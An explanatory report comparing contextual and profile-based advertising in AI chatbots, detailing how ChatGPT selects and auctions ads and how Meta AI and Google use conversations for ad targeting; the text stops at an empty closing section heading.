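# Contextual and profile-based advertising in AI chatbots

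## What is the difference between contextual and profile-based advertising in a chatbot?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, belongs to the US company OpenAI and has more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI and Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, have begun to sell advertising in their chatbots. Like anyone who sells advertising, they must decide which ads to show to whom.

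Contextual advertising means choosing an ad based on what is on the screen now. In a chatbot, that is the current message or the current thread (a single conversation from its first message to its last). Profile-based advertising means choosing an ad based on stored or inferred facts about a person from outside the current thread, such as from earlier conversations or purchase records. Regulators and advertisers mostly call this "behavioural" advertising.

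Advertising in ChatGPT is new but growing fast. OpenAI began a trial in the United States on 9 February 2026, showing labelled ads below answers to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI counted 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). The latest figure, from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, is an annual rate of $3 billion on Cyber Monday, the big online sales day after Thanksgiving, up from $2 billion less than a month before (quoted in Gupta, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*). That rate is flattering because it multiplies a single day's revenue,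 an implied $8 million or so, by 365, and Friar cautioned against overselling it. Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's total revenue, which runs at about $50 billion a year.

### Two kinds of ad on the web

Matching an ad to its surroundings is older than the internet. Print advertisers did it by picking the magazine or the billboard, as Hogan, Chator and colleagues note in *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025). On the web, the surroundings are a page or a search query, and the advertiser doesn't need to know anything about the visitor. A 2009 report on online advertising by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, gives the example of someone who sees an ad for tennis rackets only because they visited a tennis site or searched for shops that sell rackets.

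Matching an ad to a person required more technology, which grew out of the way websites filled their banner space. In the late 1990s, a site would leave a gap in its page for an advertising network to fill. Because one network served many unrelated sites, it could recognise the same browser on all of them. The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000), a report to Congress, illustrates the process with a fictional shopper, Joe Smith.

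Joe opens the golf-bag page of a sporting-goods site. An invisible link in the page's code makes his browser contact an advertising network and send it the page's address. The network sends back an ad and a cookie, a small text file with an identification number, which the browser stores and returns to the network at every later contact. Joe next searches a travel site for "Hawaii" and sees an ad for rental cars, which is contextual because it was chosen to match the site's subject. The network adds "Hawaii" to the record under Joe's cookie number, and later adds the books about golf courses that he browses at an online bookshop. A week later, on a news site unrelated to golf or travel, Joe sees an ad for golf holidays in Hawaii. This ad is profile-based because the network chose it using the record of his earlier browsing.

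The networks were doing this on a large scale by 2000. DoubleClick, the biggest, had about 100 million profiles, and its rival Engage advertised 800 categories of interest. Joe, like most people, would not have known that the record existed.

A cookie identifies a browser, though, so a person who deletes it or changes browser starts afresh. Accounts are more durable. *Opinion 2/2010 on online behavioural advertising* (2010), by the Article 29 Working Party, the European Union's advisory body on data protection, distinguishes predictive profiles, which a company infers from behaviour, from explicit profiles, which contain what people enter when they register. It adds that a login can turn a predictive profile into an explicit one. The record is then linked to a name or an e-mail address.

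A company can build a profile from its own records, without tracking people across sites. An online bookshop does this when it recommends travel books to a customer who bought some last year. The FTC staff left this "first party" practice out of the voluntary principles they proposed in 2009. They reasoned that the customer can see where the recommendation came from, and can complain to the shop or leave it. A chatbot that uses its own records of past conversations to choose ads resembles the bookshop, but the content of those records makes the comparison weaker. People discuss their health, money and relationships with chatbots, and few do so with a bookshop.

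### What a chatbot has to work with

When a user sends a message, the chatbot's software combines it with the provider's standing instructions and the conversation so far, then passes all of this text to the language model. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of web tracking on 20 chatbots, describes this combined text, which engineers call the context window. Without the earlier messages, a follow-up such as "and in a wider fitting?" would make no sense. This matters for advertising because the provider already has the text of the conversation, which the product needs to work, whereas Joe Smith's network had to build a tracking system to learn what he had looked at before.

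The context window may also hold memory, the facts and summaries that a chatbot keeps about a user from one thread to the next. Jazlan and colleagues distinguish saved memories, which a user creates by asking the chatbot to remember something ("I'm vegan"), from reference memories, which the provider's software infers from past chats without being asked. Users can usually switch memory off, and many chatbots offer a private or temporary mode that doesn't use it. ChatGPT shows no ads in that mode.

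The last kind of data is account data, such as a name, an e-mail address and perhaps an age. An e-mail address reveals little about a person's tastes, but a shop that has the same address can use it to match its customer to the chatbot's user. Chatbots often require a login for features such as chat history, so they have users' addresses more often than ordinary websites do.

### Five scopes of data

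An ad system can use some or all of this material. The scale below runs from narrowest to widest scope.

| Scope | What it contains | Kind of advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Latest message | The words that the user has just sent | Contextual |
| 2. Current thread | Everything that the user and the chatbot have written since the conversation began | Contextual by the usual definition, but disputed |
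| 3. Past chats and memory | Earlier threads, saved facts, inferred summaries | Profile-based |
| 4. Behaviour towards ads | Ads that the user has viewed, clicked, hidden or reported | Profile-based |
| 5. Data from outside the chatbot | Purchases, visits to other sites, advertisers' customer lists, connected apps | Profile-based |

ChatGPT users can turn ads personalization on or off, and this setting separates scope 2 from scope 3. When it is off, OpenAI chooses ads based on the current thread and basic context such as general location and language, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. When it is on, OpenAI can also use past chats, memory and the user's interactions with ads.

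The table has no row for general location. A device's internet address reveals its rough location whenever it connects, and the Article 29 Working Party counted this kind of location as contextual for search engines. Age is harder to classify. OpenAI withholds ads from accounts it believes belong to minors, and when a user's stated age is not enough, it predicts their age from signals that include usage over time and the general topics they discuss. So even a user whose ads are purely contextual may be seeing them because OpenAI has judged from their usage that they are an adult.

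Whether ads based on the current chat thread count as contextual is disputed, because the accepted definitions predate such threads. The FTC staff had in mind a visit to a single page or a single search query, and they said that a practice stops being contextual once a company retains the data for purposes beyond delivering the immediate ad or search result. The Article 29 Working Party also counted the previous search query as context. A thread can run to hundreds of messages over several months, and the provider normally keeps it. It can also reveal far more than a query does. In *When Conversation Becomes Inventory*, the advertising executive Shachar Orren gives the example of someone asking about dishwashers who may, over a series of messages, disclose a house move, a tight budget and a concern for the environment. The argument for calling these ads contextual is that the user wrote the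 thread, can scroll back through it, and would expect an ad beneath it to have some connection with it. That argument is strong for a short thread about one purchase and gets weaker as the thread grows.

### One question, five ads

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot, "Which running shoes should I buy?" The user and the ads here are invented.

A system that uses only the latest message can detect that the user wants running shoes. It shows an ad for a big brand's general range, and anyone else who typed the same words in the same place would probably see the same ad.

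The ad changes if the system also uses the rest of the current thread. Twenty minutes earlier, the user asked for a training plan for a first marathon, mentioned having wide feet and set a limit of $120. The ad is now for a cushioned long-distance shoe in a wide fitting, at $110. It is a better ad, and the user can easily see why it appeared.

Past chats and memory let the system use details that the user has not mentioned today. In March the user asked the chatbot to remember that they eat a vegan diet, and in June they talked at length about getting a newborn to sleep. The system might now pick a shoe made without leather, or advertise a running pushchair instead of shoes. Either could be welcome, but neither follows from anything in the current thread, and a user who has forgotten the June conversation may find the pushchair ad unsettling.

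The system can also use the user's past responses to ads. Last month this user hid two ads from the maker of the leather-free shoe and clicked on three clearance sales, so the system drops that brand and shows a discount retailer instead. These responses are evidence of how to sell to this person, which is separate from what the person needs.

When an ad is targeted using outside data, the conversation hardly matters. For example, a running shop uploads a list of past customers' e-mail addresses, called a custom audience, and one address matches the user's account. The shop included this customer because they bought running shoes 14 months ago, and a regular runner would need a new pair by about now. The user sees an ad for the latest version of the same model, and the chat determines only when it appears.

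Connected apps could widen this last scope considerably, since an assistant with access to a user's e-mail or calendar holds facts that the user never typed into a chat. OpenAI has such an assistant, called "dots". According to a spokesperson in Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*, the company does not use information from dots to target ads, including information gathered through connected apps.

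### How advertisers buy ads and count results

Several advertisers usually want the space under a question about running shoes, so an automated auction chooses among them just before the ad appears. Each advertiser sets its maximum bid in advance. It may bid for views, also called impressions and priced by the thousand, or for clicks, in which case it pays nothing when people ignore the ad. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click.

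Click auctions commonly weigh each bid by the predicted click-through rate, which is the proportion of views that lead to a click, because the seller of the space earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. The highest bid therefore does not always win. Suppose a department store bids $5 per click and one viewer in a hundred is expected to click. Each view is then worth 5 cents to the seller. If a specialist running shop bids $3 but two viewers in a hundred are expected to click, each view is worth 6 cents and the running shop wins. A profile is commercially useful if knowledge of the person improves the forecast of who will click, because the same space then earns more.

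Advertisers care more about conversions than clicks. A conversion is the purchase, sign-up or other action the advertiser wanted, and conversion measurement links it to an earlier ad view or click. If a person saw several ads before buying, attribution is the step of deciding which ones get credit. One common rule, "last touch", gives all the credit to the most recent ad, as Hogan and colleagues explain. This simple rule can mislead. A person who asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy was probably going to buy some anyway, so a sale that follows the ad is weak evidence that the ad caused it.

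Measurement also makes the two kinds of advertising harder to distinguish. A chatbot provider could choose every ad using only the latest message and still learn, through conversion measurement, which ads led to purchases on other companies' sites. If the provider stores those purchases in a user's record and uses them to choose that user's next ad, it has moved from scope 1 to scope 5.

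## How does ChatGPT choose an ad?

*How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, a post published on OpenAI's *Engineering* blog on 21 October 2026, describes the company's system. An ad stack is the chain of software that picks and delivers an ad. Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, two of OpenAI's engineering leads, wrote the post and later gave further examples to the trade publication AdExchanger, as did Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads. Almost everything known about the process comes from the company. Outsiders can record which ads appear, but they cannot see how the system chooses them.

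A language model reads the conversation and writes search queries for ads that might suit it. Other software finds matching ads, discards the unsuitable ones and holds an auction among the rest.

### Reading the conversation

OpenAI calls the language model at the centre of ad selection the orchestrator. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes it as "post-trained", meaning that OpenAI trained a general language model further for a particular job. A separate system writes ChatGPT's answers. The orchestrator summarises the conversation in text, infers what the user is trying to do, and writes one or more queries.

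On a search engine, advertisers bid on words in the user's query. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* warns advertisers not to expect this kind of matching in ChatGPT. The orchestrator writes the query instead of the user, and advertisers never see it. Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, has told advertisers not to expect reports on the prompts or inferred intentions behind their ads.

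In an example from the post, retold in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite National Park and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator may write the query "shoes appropriate for hiking trip". The user never said that the shoes were for the trip, so the query depends on a guess about the user's purpose. The guess is probably reasonable, but keyword matching would not have produced it. Even an ad that draws only on the current thread can therefore depend on something the user did not write.

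According to the post, most ad systems respond to one "discrete" unit of intent at a time. ChatGPT's ad sessions are "stateful", a term that *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) takes from the post. A stateful program keeps a working record between requests instead of treating each one as the first. Here, the system records the user's aims and has to separate current ones from stale ones.

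Suppose a user asks for hotels near Yosemite, mentions that they have booked a cabin, and then asks what to pack. A program that tracks the user's aims can treat lodging as settled and look for rain jacket ads, whereas one that pooled all the words in the thread would still find "hotels" and might advertise one. If the user is still choosing a camera too, the orchestrator can write one query for packing and another for the camera.

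The record also lets the system wait before showing an ad. OpenAI wants to avoid showing one before the user's goal is clear, or switching to an unrelated ad whenever the subject changes, AdExchanger reports. The goal does not have to be a purchase. Gopalratnam gives the example of a person who asks how to format a CV and sees an ad for a graphic design service.

### From a query to a shortlist

A query and a suitable ad may have no words in common. For example, the query "shoes appropriate for hiking trip" should match an ad for "waterproof trail boots". The system therefore compares meanings, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The model that produces these lists is trained to give similar ones to texts that people use in similar ways.

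In a simplified example with two numbers per embedding, the hiking query is (0.9, 0.2), an ad for trail boots is (0.8, 0.3) and an ad for mortgages is (0.1, 0.9). On a graph, the boot ad is 0.14 away from the query and the mortgage ad is 1.06 away, so the boot ad is the better match. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the comparison works in much the same way.

Measuring the distance to every ad would take too long, because ChatGPT receives "millions of requests per minute", according to Datta. The system therefore uses an approximate-neighbour index, which arranges the embeddings in advance so that a search can check only the relevant region. This is faster, but it occasionally misses the closest match.

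Advertisers can influence this stage by describing their product well. The system uses an ad's title, its text and the page it links to. It also uses context hints, which are an advertiser's plain-language descriptions of the conversations in which its ad would be useful. For example, a shoe shop might write "people training for a first marathon who need a wide fitting". OpenAI recommends describing needs and situations like this instead of listing keywords.

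Hints give advertisers less control than the keywords they buy on search engines. OpenAI's guide to the basics says that hints help guide matching but do not guarantee that an ad will run in any given conversation. They also cannot exclude conversations or limit an ad to certain places or hours. Advertisers have separate controls for geography, and some qualify for an exclusion tool called Negative Phrases, which OpenAI intends for narrow requirements in a brand's own policies. The orchestrator's interpretation therefore matters more than the advertiser's instructions, and an advertiser whose ad keeps appearing in the wrong conversations has few ways to find out why.

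According to EconoTimes, the candidates then go through several checks. Some assess whether the ad is eligible, how relevant it is and how likely the user is to engage with it. Others enforce the advertiser's targeting choices and OpenAI's policies, spread each campaign's budget over time, and remove duplicates.

An ad can match the subject of a conversation without helping the user with what they are trying to do. Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads*, an analysis of mobile traffic captured before the October post, includes a conversation about visiting the Great Wall and the Forbidden City. The ad below it was for the delivery service Grubhub, with the headline "Get Chinese Food Delivered", which would not help someone plan a trip to China. The same account received a more useful ad, for a tour of the Great Wall, in a conversation about booking tours in Beijing.

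### When no ad appears

The process often selects no ad, which the post calls "an ordinary, successful outcome". The user's aim may be unclear, or no advertiser may have anything suitable. An ad may also arrive too late, because ChatGPT does not delay its answer while the ad system works. A final check drops late ads and any that now look inappropriate.

OpenAI is under some commercial pressure to show ads in more conversations. It has signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill ChatGPT's unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Both companies make software that lets advertisers buy space across many sites. With more bidders, more conversations will have a suitable ad, and the ads need not get worse if the relevance checks stay as strict as before.

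ChatGPT is not supposed to show ads in sensitive conversations, regardless of advertiser demand. According to OpenAI's help page for users, ads cannot appear near the topics of personal health, mental health or politics. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company's placement checks are also meant to keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. People could not review millions of requests a minute, so OpenAI converts its written policies into machine-learning models that classify conversations.

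Datta said that people discussing their own mental health should not be shown an ad, but that an ad may be acceptable if they are learning about mental illness in general. OpenAI sets a "pretty high bar" for showing one in that case. A student who asks how psychiatrists' views of depression changed over the twentieth century might therefore see an ad for a bookshop, but a student who writes that they can't get out of bed shouldn't see one.

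This protection is narrower than a user would expect from the help page, which excludes mental health without distinguishing personal from general questions. The wording on physical health has narrowed too. In January 2026 OpenAI promised no ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The help page now refers to "personal health", which could allow ads beside a general question such as how vaccines work. Some health and financial companies can advertise in ChatGPT if they meet extra criteria, though not beside sensitive conversations. OpenAI does not accept political ads.

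The distinction between personal and general is sensible in principle, because a ban on every mention of health would cover recipes and running shoes, but it is hard to apply. "What are the symptoms of burnout?" could come from a manager preparing a talk or from someone close to collapse. Earlier messages may show which, but sometimes the user reveals it only after the ad has appeared. The classifier also has to process the most private parts of a conversation to keep ads away from them.

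OpenAI's help pages give no error rate for these models, but even a very good classifier would make many mistakes at ChatGPT's scale. If ChatGPT received two million requests a minute and 1% were sensitive, a classifier that caught 99.9% of the sensitive ones would still miss 20 a minute, or nearly 29,000 a day. Most of those would not lead to an ad, because they would fail some other check or come from people whose plans have no ads.

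### The auction

If several ads survive, an auction decides among them. Accounts differ slightly on whether the orchestrator makes the final decision. AdExchanger reports that it does, while EconoTimes reports that the model only nominates candidates and a separate auction tool determines placement and price. Search Engine Journal agrees with EconoTimes, so the orchestrator probably starts the auction and supplies the candidates but does not pick the winner.

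OpenAI calls the method a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but has not published its exact formula. The textbook form works like the earlier auction between the department store and the running shop, with relevance in place of the predicted click-through rate. It adds a second-price rule, under which the winner pays only what it needed to bid to match the runner-up's score.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
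|---|---|---|
| Maximum bid per click | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| Relevance | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Score (bid × relevance) | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Ad B wins despite its lower bid. To match A's score of 2.0, B would have needed to bid 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50, so its advertiser pays $2.50 for a click instead of the $3.00 it bid.

Charging the winner this way encourages honest bids, which is the reason Awan gave for a pricing method "very similar" to a second-price auction. Suppose a click is worth $3 to B. If B bids only $2.40, its score falls to 1.92 and it loses a click it could have bought for $2.50. If B bids $4, it still pays $2.50 and gains nothing. But if A had bid $7, for a score of 2.8, B's $4 bid would have won at a price of $3.50, 50 cents more than the click is worth to B.

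This logic holds when one advertiser wins the whole space. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has begun testing placements that contain several advertisers. Auction theorists have shown that when several positions are for sale and each winner pays just enough to beat the next-highest bid, honest bidding is not always the best strategy. An advertiser may do better by bidding low and taking a cheaper position.

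OpenAI claims that usefulness comes first. In AdExchanger's account, the orchestrator factors in what an ad is worth to the advertiser only after confirming that the ad has value for the user. By that account, an unhelpful ad cannot run, however high its bid. Among the ads that pass this check, though, the textbook auction formula lets a higher bid make up for lower relevance. If ad A raised its bid from $5 to $6.50, its score would be 2.6, and it would beat an ad twice as relevant. How well the system protects users therefore depends on how much user value OpenAI requires and how heavily it weighs relevance, and it has published neither.

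"Relevance" also covers more than how well an ad fits the conversation. Awan said that predictions of clicks and conversions are partly based on a user's preference for certain brands, and that a brand's popularity, the quality of its web page and the distinctiveness of its product can matter too. One example was a small company selling shoes to people whose feet are different sizes, which could beat a richer rival because its product is unusual. However, such a company can be at a disadvantage if it is new and few people have heard of it.

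Advertisers can set a budget and a goal, such as more clicks or more sales leads, and let OpenAI's software choose the bids. In a campaign that aims for conversions, the advertiser may still pay for each click, even if no purchase follows.

### What the user sees

The winning ad usually appears below the answer with a label. A model other than the orchestrator writes a short, neutral introduction to it. OpenAI is also testing ads with several pictures, which appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is ready.

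The rest of the ad can also change to suit the conversation. Since 30 October, OpenAI's system has been able to rewrite an ad's headline and description, translate them, and send the user to a different page of the advertiser's site. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*, this feature, called creative enhancements, is on unless the advertiser turns it off. The advertiser does not approve each version and cannot preview them all.

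A shop might submit one ad for "running shoes for every runner". A user training for a marathon could then see "Cushioned shoes for your first marathon" with a link to the long-distance range. The system can base the new wording and link on the subject of the conversation or on the user's interests, so the wording of an ad can be contextual or profile-based, just as the choice of ad can.

### What ads personalization adds

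Everything described so far requires only the current thread. When ads personalization is on, the orchestrator can also use "nonsensitive information about the user's past conversations", according to the post.

Awan used the Yosemite trip again to explain the difference. A purely contextual system would respond to the word "Yosemite" with an ad for a nearby hotel. ChatGPT can leave out that ad if the user mentioned in an earlier conversation that they had booked a place to stay. If the user talked about hiking, it might advertise hiking shoes, even when the conversation is not about Yosemite. For example, if the shoes go on sale a few days later, the user might see an ad for the discount while asking ChatGPT to help revise a work email.

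This is a clear case of profile-based advertising. Nothing in the email thread relates to shoes, so the ad can only come from a stored record of what the user wanted or of what the system predicted they would like. It resembles the golf holiday ad that followed the fictional Joe Smith to a news site.

OpenAI's executives describe the role of personal information in different ways. At an industry conference in New York, Samantha Jacobson, OpenAI's vice-president for monetization partnerships, said that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less", and that earlier attempts at personalization had "felt really creepy". Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* interprets this as a move away from profiles that record where people live, how many children they have and what car they drive. Yet in one of Awan's examples, ChatGPT would not show a rental car ad to a traveller who had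 said they owned a car and planned to drive.

The two positions are partly compatible. Jacobson was playing down fixed attributes that advertisers use to pick an audience, while Awan was describing facts that help OpenAI judge what a person needs. But the same fact about someone's car could serve either purpose. The two uses differ in who holds the fact and how it affects the choice of ad.

Past chats would affect the auction above through relevance. Suppose they show that the user has wanted the shoe in ad A for weeks, which raises A's relevance from 0.4 to 0.6. A's score is now 3.0, which beats B's 2.4, and A's advertiser pays 2.4 ÷ 0.6 = $4.00 per click. The user sees a different ad even though the bids and the current conversation are the same.

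Because past chats can influence ads, the sensitive-topic filter has to keep a conversation about panic attacks from affecting the choice of ads the next week, as well as keep ads out of the conversation itself. Failures of the first kind are harder to notice. Users can see when an ad appears beside a discussion of their health, but if an ad for a meditation course appears beside a recipe, they can check little besides the "About this ad" panel, where OpenAI explains why an ad appeared.

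Personalization also makes the system harder to assess from outside. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that ads were drawing clicks at a reasonable rate but that problems arose after the click. An ad on an irrelevant topic may be a mistake, or it may be personalization working as intended, like the hiking shoes in the email chat. Buchodi's traffic data doesn't show how common the second case is. One account received six different ads in six conversations on different topics, which fits contextual matching, but Buchodi found no evidence either way on whether past conversations also played a part.

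### Settings and regional defaults

Two switches under "Ad controls" in ChatGPT's settings control ad personalization. The main one is "Personalize ads". The switch beneath it, "Past chats and memory", controls only the use of earlier conversations and stored facts.

| Personalize ads | Past chats and memory | What can inform the choice of ad |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Current thread, general location and language, ad history and topics, past chats and memory |
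| On | Off | Current thread, general location and language, ad history and topics |
| Off | No effect | Current thread, general location and language |

"Ad history" means the ads a user has seen or interacted with, and "topics" are subjects OpenAI uses to make ads more relevant to that user. Users can view and delete both lists. After a user deletes this data, OpenAI stops using it for ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days. Hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, but if a user asks ChatGPT about an ad, it can refer back to that conversation in later chats.

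If a user leaves memory on for answers but turns ads personalization off, a stored fact could still enter the text used to choose a contextual ad. For example, ChatGPT might remember that the user is vegan and recommend a shoe without leather, and that recommendation becomes part of the current thread. OpenAI's help page lists "personalized model responses" among the data it can use when personalization is on, which implies that it excludes them when the setting is off. The page does not explain how the system separates these responses from the rest of the thread.

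Turning off personalization does not reduce the number of ads. A user on the free plan can remove ads by choosing an ad-free version with fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation, or by paying for a higher plan.

The defaults depend on where the user lives. According to OpenAI's help page, personalized ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. Users there start with ads based on the current thread, so they have no personalization to turn off. The word "initially" suggests that OpenAI may introduce personalization later. The exception does not cover the United Kingdom.

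The help page does not state a default for the United States and other countries. AdExchanger writes of users who have "opted into" personalized ads, which suggests that the setting is off by default. Digiday reports that OpenAI uses signals from people's wider use of ChatGPT "unless they switch personalisation off", which suggests that it is on by default. The help page fits Digiday's version better. It tells users that they can turn personalization off at any time but doesn't say that they must turn it on, and its picture of the settings screen shows both switches on. Personalization is therefore probably on from the start for most people who see ads in ChatGPT outside the EEA and Switzerland, though the picture doesn't prove it.

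## What do other AI assistants do with conversations when they sell ads?

ChatGPT's ads start from the conversation because OpenAI had never sold advertising before and knew little else about its users. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold ads long before they had chatbots and already kept records of what people click, watch or buy, so a conversation adds to what they know about someone. Anthropic and Perplexity have decided not to run ads.

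### Meta AI

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they see. The change took effect on 16 December 2025 and covers voice and text chats. People can talk to Meta AI in Meta's apps Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and more than a billion people a month were using it when Meta announced the change.

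Meta gives the example of a person who chats with its assistant about hiking. The company may conclude that they are interested in hiking, as it would if they had liked a page on the subject, and then show them hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Both chats and likes become evidence of an interest, but a chat can reveal far more.

These ads can appear days after the conversation and in a different app. A person might ask Meta AI about trails on Instagram on Monday and see an ad for boots on Facebook on Thursday, with nothing on the screen linking the ad to the conversation. By then the conversation is a past chat (scope 3). Meta combines past chats with people's responses to ads (scope 4) and their activity on its social networks and on other companies' sites (scope 5).

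Meta's data covers more than what users type. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, from Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback. Meta's revised policy also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user, so someone who asks Meta AI for birthday present ideas for a friend who fishes could be adding to the friend's record. *Meta utilise vos conversations IA pour vous cibler avec de la publicité*, from the French technology site Génération-NT, adds pictures uploaded to Meta's image generator, and photos, videos and conversations captured by its smart glasses.

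Meta said only that the change would apply in "most regions". Génération-NT names the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the exceptions and attributes this to their data-protection laws.

TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reports that users cannot opt out of having their conversations inform ads. Meta points people to its Ads Preferences, where they can choose to see fewer ads about a topic such as hiking but cannot keep a conversation out of the ad system. TechRadar reported that WhatsApp conversations would not inform ads for the time being, but Meta's own wording limits this exception to people who have not added WhatsApp to the same Accounts Center, the tool that links a person's Meta accounts, as other accounts such as Instagram.

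Meta also says that it does not use conversations about certain topics to show ads, including religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. Meta introduces the list with "such as", so it may be incomplete, but it does not mention debt, divorce or bereavement. People discuss these topics with chatbots, and they interest advertisers.

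*Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta announced it would also personalise Meta AI's replies using data from other businesses, which already informed its ads. The change was to start in July in the United States and several other countries. Users can turn this personalisation off, but Meta still collects the data. For example, if someone looks at tents in an online shop, Meta AI might include camping in its holiday suggestions. An enthusiastic reply would then confirm an interest that the ad system had only inferred.

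### Google

Google shows ads in its search engine's two AI features but not in the separate Gemini app, which is Google's closest equivalent to ChatGPT. The search features are AI Overviews, which are summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, which answers at length and takes follow-up questions.

Google began testing ads in AI Mode in May 2025. In Google's example, a person asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources, and an ad for a website builder appears with the step-by-step answer. *Google expands ad placements in AI Mode results* (Oboh, 2025) reports that more users were seeing such ads inside AI answers by November. In October 2026 Google extended them to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia, and Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were due to follow by the end of the year.

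At the same time, Google introduced "multiturn" ads in the United States. These appear with answers to follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) describes someone who searches for a laptop, asks AI Mode to keep to models under $1,000, and sees an ad with the second answer. Searches in AI Mode are on average three times as long as ordinary ones, by Google's count, so even a first question gives the ad system more information than a few keywords would.

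Google had a financial reason to do this. Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%* quotes Google's business chief, Philipp Schindler, telling investors that AI Mode had been bringing in less ad revenue. Google reports that people click on sponsored products in AI Mode about as often as on unpaid ones. That could mean the ads are useful, or that people do not notice the difference. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* questions whether the figure would hold for text ads, which are less eye-catching than product pictures.

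Like OpenAI, Google can write an ad to suit the conversation. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes a format in which the company's Gemini model builds the ad around the user's question, such as how to make a house smell like a spa. In another format, Highlighted Answers, an ad can appear in AI Mode's list of recommendations, whereas ChatGPT's ads usually appear below the answer.

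Google says that ads in AI Mode reflect the user's interests as well as the query and the context of the response. According to Google's *Ads that respect your privacy*, the activity that informs its ads includes the sites people visit, the apps they use and the things they have searched for. Two people who ask AI Mode the same question can therefore see different ads, even the first time they use it. Users can limit this personalization with the controls in My Ad Center.

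#### Email and photos

Since January 2026 Google has offered a feature called Personal Intelligence, which lets AI Mode draw on a user's Gmail and Google Photos. It is off until the user connects those apps. If someone asks for restaurants near their hotel, AI Mode can find the hotel booking in their email and the places they ate on earlier trips.

In March Google said that people who connected their apps would see no ads in AI Mode for the time being, but in October it began testing ads for them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* quotes the new help text, in which Google promises that ads "will not be based directly on" a user's inbox or photo library. But Search may take "summaries, excerpts and inferences" from them to personalise its answers, and Google may use the same information to choose ads. Advertisers get no access to the connected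 apps.

The word "directly" matters here because an email could still influence an ad indirectly. For example, a user's inbox might contain a booking for a hotel in Lisbon in May. Under this rule, Google would not scan the inbox just to pick an ad. But if the user asks AI Mode what to pack, it may read the booking and make a note of the trip, and that note may then lead to an ad for a walking tour.

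Google's "summaries" can also include complete messages. On an earlier help page for the feature, Google explained how it trains its models on such summaries and said that when an email is brief or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email". The passage concerns training, so it does not prove that whole emails reach the ad system.

Fast Company Middle East reports that AI Mode's answers, including those that draw on email, go into a record called Search Services History, which Google uses for targeted ads. Disconnecting Gmail stops further access, but according to Google's help page, it deletes nothing from that history. A user who changes their mind has to delete the history as well.

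The change also makes Google's public statements inconsistent. In *Ads that respect your privacy*, Google says without qualification that it does not use data from Drive, Gmail or Photos for ads. Its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* is more accurate because it makes an exception for people who connect Photos to a service that supports ads, such as Search.

#### The Gemini app

Google has softened its position on ads in the Gemini app. In December 2025 its head of global ads, Dan Taylor, dismissed a report that ads were coming in 2026 and said there were "no current plans", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025). Android Authority (2026) reported that by April Schindler was telling investors that an ad format that worked in AI Mode could move to the app.

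For now, the Gemini app has no ads, and its conversations do not inform ads elsewhere. Google says in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the questions and answers published with it, last updated on 26 October, that chats "are not being used to show you ads" and that it will announce any change clearly. However, when a person uses Gemini with another Google service, such as YouTube, that service may save the activity under its own policy, so a video found through Gemini could end up in a viewing history that does inform ads.

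Google may soon use Gemini chats to target ads. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026), published on 5 December, describes a job listing at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, for work on ads in the Gemini app. It also reports a forthcoming option that would let Google use Gemini chats to tailor the ads people see in Search. If Google introduces this option, Gemini chats would feed an existing ad profile, much as Meta AI chats do, but users would apparently have a choice that Meta does not offer.

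### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

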